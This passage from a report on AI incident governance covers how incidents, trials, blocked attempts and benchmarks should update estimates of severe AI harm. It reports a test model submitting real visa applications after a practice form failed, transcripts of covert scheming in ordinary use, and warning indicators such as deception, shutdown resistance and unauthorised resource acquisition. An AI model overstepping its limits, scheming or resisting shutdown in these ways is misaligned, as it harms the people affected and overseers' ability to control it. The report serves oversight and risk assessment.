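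The result depends heavily on how likely the event would be anyway. If that probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the event would raise the assessor's figure only to 29%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, so assessors should repeat the calculation with a range of values.

Two independent events would raise the figure to 86%, but two attacks that exploit the same flaw may provide little more evidence than one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems.

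An event may also involve a model that its developer has since replaced. If there is a 50% chance that the new model is too different for the event to be relevant, the figure for the new model is about 38%, halfway between 20% and 56%.

### Candidate events, from strongest to weakest

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they could establish about severe harm. Each tests a different claim, so a developer should state the claim before citing the evidence.

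| Event | Claim it would test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed misuse with a traced AI contribution | The model does not give real attackers serious help | Logs show the model completing a step at which the same attackers had failed without it |
| Uplift in a realistic trial | The model makes beginners at least twice as likely to succeed | A large trial's confidence interval lies wholly below a doubling |
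| Blocked attempts | Hardly anyone tries to use the model for attacks | Investigators confirm harmful intent behind many blocked requests |
| Overstepping in ordinary use | The model keeps to its instructions outside tests | Logs confirm the same kind of overstep in several unrelated products |
| Benchmark scores | The model lacks the knowledge a beginner would need | The model matches experts on questions its developer has never seen |

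Confirmed misuse ranks first among these events because it involves real attackers, real defences and the safeguards actually in place. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that to trace the AI's part, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools it used. Investigators often lack the authority to demand this information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation even when a company reports an incident.

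Even good logs may not show what the attackers would have managed without AI. A trial can estimate this because it has a comparison group. Jackson and colleagues suggest using trials to check risk models one part at a time. For example, if a model assumes that AI doubles a novice hacker's chance of completing a task, researchers can compare that assumption with a trial's result before using the result to update the model.

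Trials of dangerous skills have to use harmless substitute tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift on pairs of substitute and real tasks, and would accept a correlation of 0.25 between the two measures. This is a low standard, because one measure would then account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The method also requires results on the real task, which nobody can ethically collect when that task is building a working biological weapon.

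Blocked attempts show people are asking for help, but not whether the model would have given useful help. A company can make the count more informative by planting imitation requests. If its filter catches 60 of 100 planted requests and 30 real ones in the same month, about 50 real ones probably arrived. This estimate assumes real attackers word their requests in much the same way as the testers.

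Overstepping is more common, and its link to severe harm is less certain. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form did not load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The episode is good evidence that a model may use a real system in place of a practice one, but weak evidence that it would do so when the stakes were obvious.

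The largest count of incidents in ordinary use comes from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched for transcripts that people had shared online. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 with evidence of behaviour related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users did not set. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts reporting such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so more posting alone does not explain the rise. It may still reflect people giving agents harder tasks and more access.

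Companies hold far more cases than the public has seen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. A random sample of these episodes, scored by outsiders, would be better evidence than the few cases that companies or journalists select.

Benchmark scores come last because an attacker must complete many steps that a benchmark does not test. Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, with the evidence from exactly one harmful answer. Suppose testers use 520 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate. A clean result then carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and half that, one harmful answer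 carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, although it only about doubles the odds of the higher rate.

### Distortions and their remedies

**Safeguards can prevent an event without removing the model's ability to cause it.** In the example above, a safeguard that prevents nine attacks in ten has the same effect on the calculation as a system that misses nine reports in ten. Testing the model with its safeguards off, and recording attempts as well as successes, lets assessors measure ability and safeguards separately.

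Schultzberg shows that once a company releases or rejects changes on test scores alone, it stops collecting the outcome data needed to check whether the scores still predict anything. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of those changes to a live trial regardless of their scores. An AI company could give vetted testers access to a random sample of the models its tests had cleared, since it cannot release a dangerous model to the public.

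**Developers can train toward the indicator**, improving the score without reducing the danger. The same can happen by accident when one AI model grades another. Suppose 70% of an old model's answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The old model scores 66%. Only 65% of a new model's answers are good, but its bad answers sound more convincing. The grader still passes 90% of the good answers but now passes 40% of the bad ones, so the new model scores 72.5% despite giving fewer good answers.

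Larger tests do not correct this error, because they measure the same misleading score more precisely. Developers need tests that outsiders write and keep secret, and people who check a sample of the grades for both versions.

**People can choose the indicators afterwards.** Suppose an assessor has ten independent warning signs in mind, each with the same probabilities as the event in the example, and announces whichever one appears. Even if the model gives no serious help, there is a 65% chance that at least one will appear (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Seeing at least one sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, and raises the estimate from 20% to 28% instead of 56%.

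Assessors can avoid this by writing down the events, their probabilities and the deadline in advance and giving an outsider a copy. Two proposals apply the idea to tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they report whether they registered those results beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public plan before anyone builds the test. Neither asks for probabilities, which an assessor needs to calculate how much a result should change the estimate.

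Written probabilities would also make disagreements easier to understand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that evidence of AI risk that convinces some people does not convince others at all. This can happen even when people agree on how strong the evidence is, because they started with different probabilities. The event in the example raises one person's probability from 20% to 56% but another's only from 2% to 9%.

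**Some paths are missing from every model.** Automated monitors also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Assessors should therefore investigate events that fit no category and assign some probability to causes they have not listed. They should also look beyond the largest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents. It cites a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

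### Proposals for risk models and early warnings

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to turn such evidence into estimates. Malcolm Murray and colleagues start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company. They estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow, first without AI and then with it. Experts judge how far a given benchmark score should change each figure, and a computer simulation combines their ranges into an estimate of annual damage.

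The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defences, and it can reflect that a model good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. It is meant to estimate whether the risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. But experts may have to supply exponentially more probabilities as the network becomes more complex, and the standard form cannot represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

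Both methods still need events, because they depend on experts to connect test scores with real attacks, and experts have few outcomes to learn from. Jackson and colleagues suggest listing each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, and reviewing the list when a new attack or a much stronger AI model appears. They also report that workshop participants saw many current estimates as lower bounds, because the estimates cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can help rank defences but cannot establish that an AI model is safe.

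Early-warning schemes rely less on numbers. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for signs of attack. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in tests. At level 3, it follows consistent patterns in several real deployments, and at level 5, people can no longer contain it and harm is widespread.

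Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now. The incidents in *Scheming in the wild* seem to fit at least level 3. But the scheme does not include an estimate of how likely level 3 is to lead to level 5, so we cannot work out how much a rise in the level changes the risk. Better monitoring could also raise the level without any change in how models behave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that harm may occur in unforeseen ways, and that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in widespread use.

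Near-miss analysis has made less progress. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although mature high-risk industries do so routinely. Several proposals would change this:

- Jackson and colleagues recommend a neutral reporting channel modelled on NASA's scheme for pilots, with legal protection for people who report in good faith.
- *when should an ai incident trigger an international response* would escalate some events before anyone confirms harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction and theft of a model's weights. It would also record near misses that expose risks for other developers.
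- An opinion piece, Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, calls for US officials and AI companies to meet every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities.

Hoefer reports that after the visa episode, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. But at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

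### Can past events reveal new kinds of harm?

A common objection to all of these proposals is that the worst AI catastrophe may not resemble anything on record. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

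Underwriters have no claims data for such events, so nobody can check the probabilities assigned to them. The scenarios are more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

Engineers can also look for hazards before any accident has happened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three established safety methods to an imagined coding agent at an AI company. It found that a sound intervention can come too late if monitoring is slow, and that routine changes in how people work can gradually weaken safeguards. A test of the model alone could miss both problems. These methods identify possible failures but do not estimate how often they will happen.

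A third reply is that an event can refute an assumption without resembling the catastrophe. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining incidents by the claims in a developer's own safety argument, so that near misses count. If a developer claims that its test environment is sealed off from the internet, one real visa application submitted from inside it disproves the claim, whatever kind of disaster the seal was meant to prevent. The proposal's main weakness, acknowledged in the paper, is that developers could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer claims. A regulator could limit this by requiring every developer to defend a minimum list of claims.
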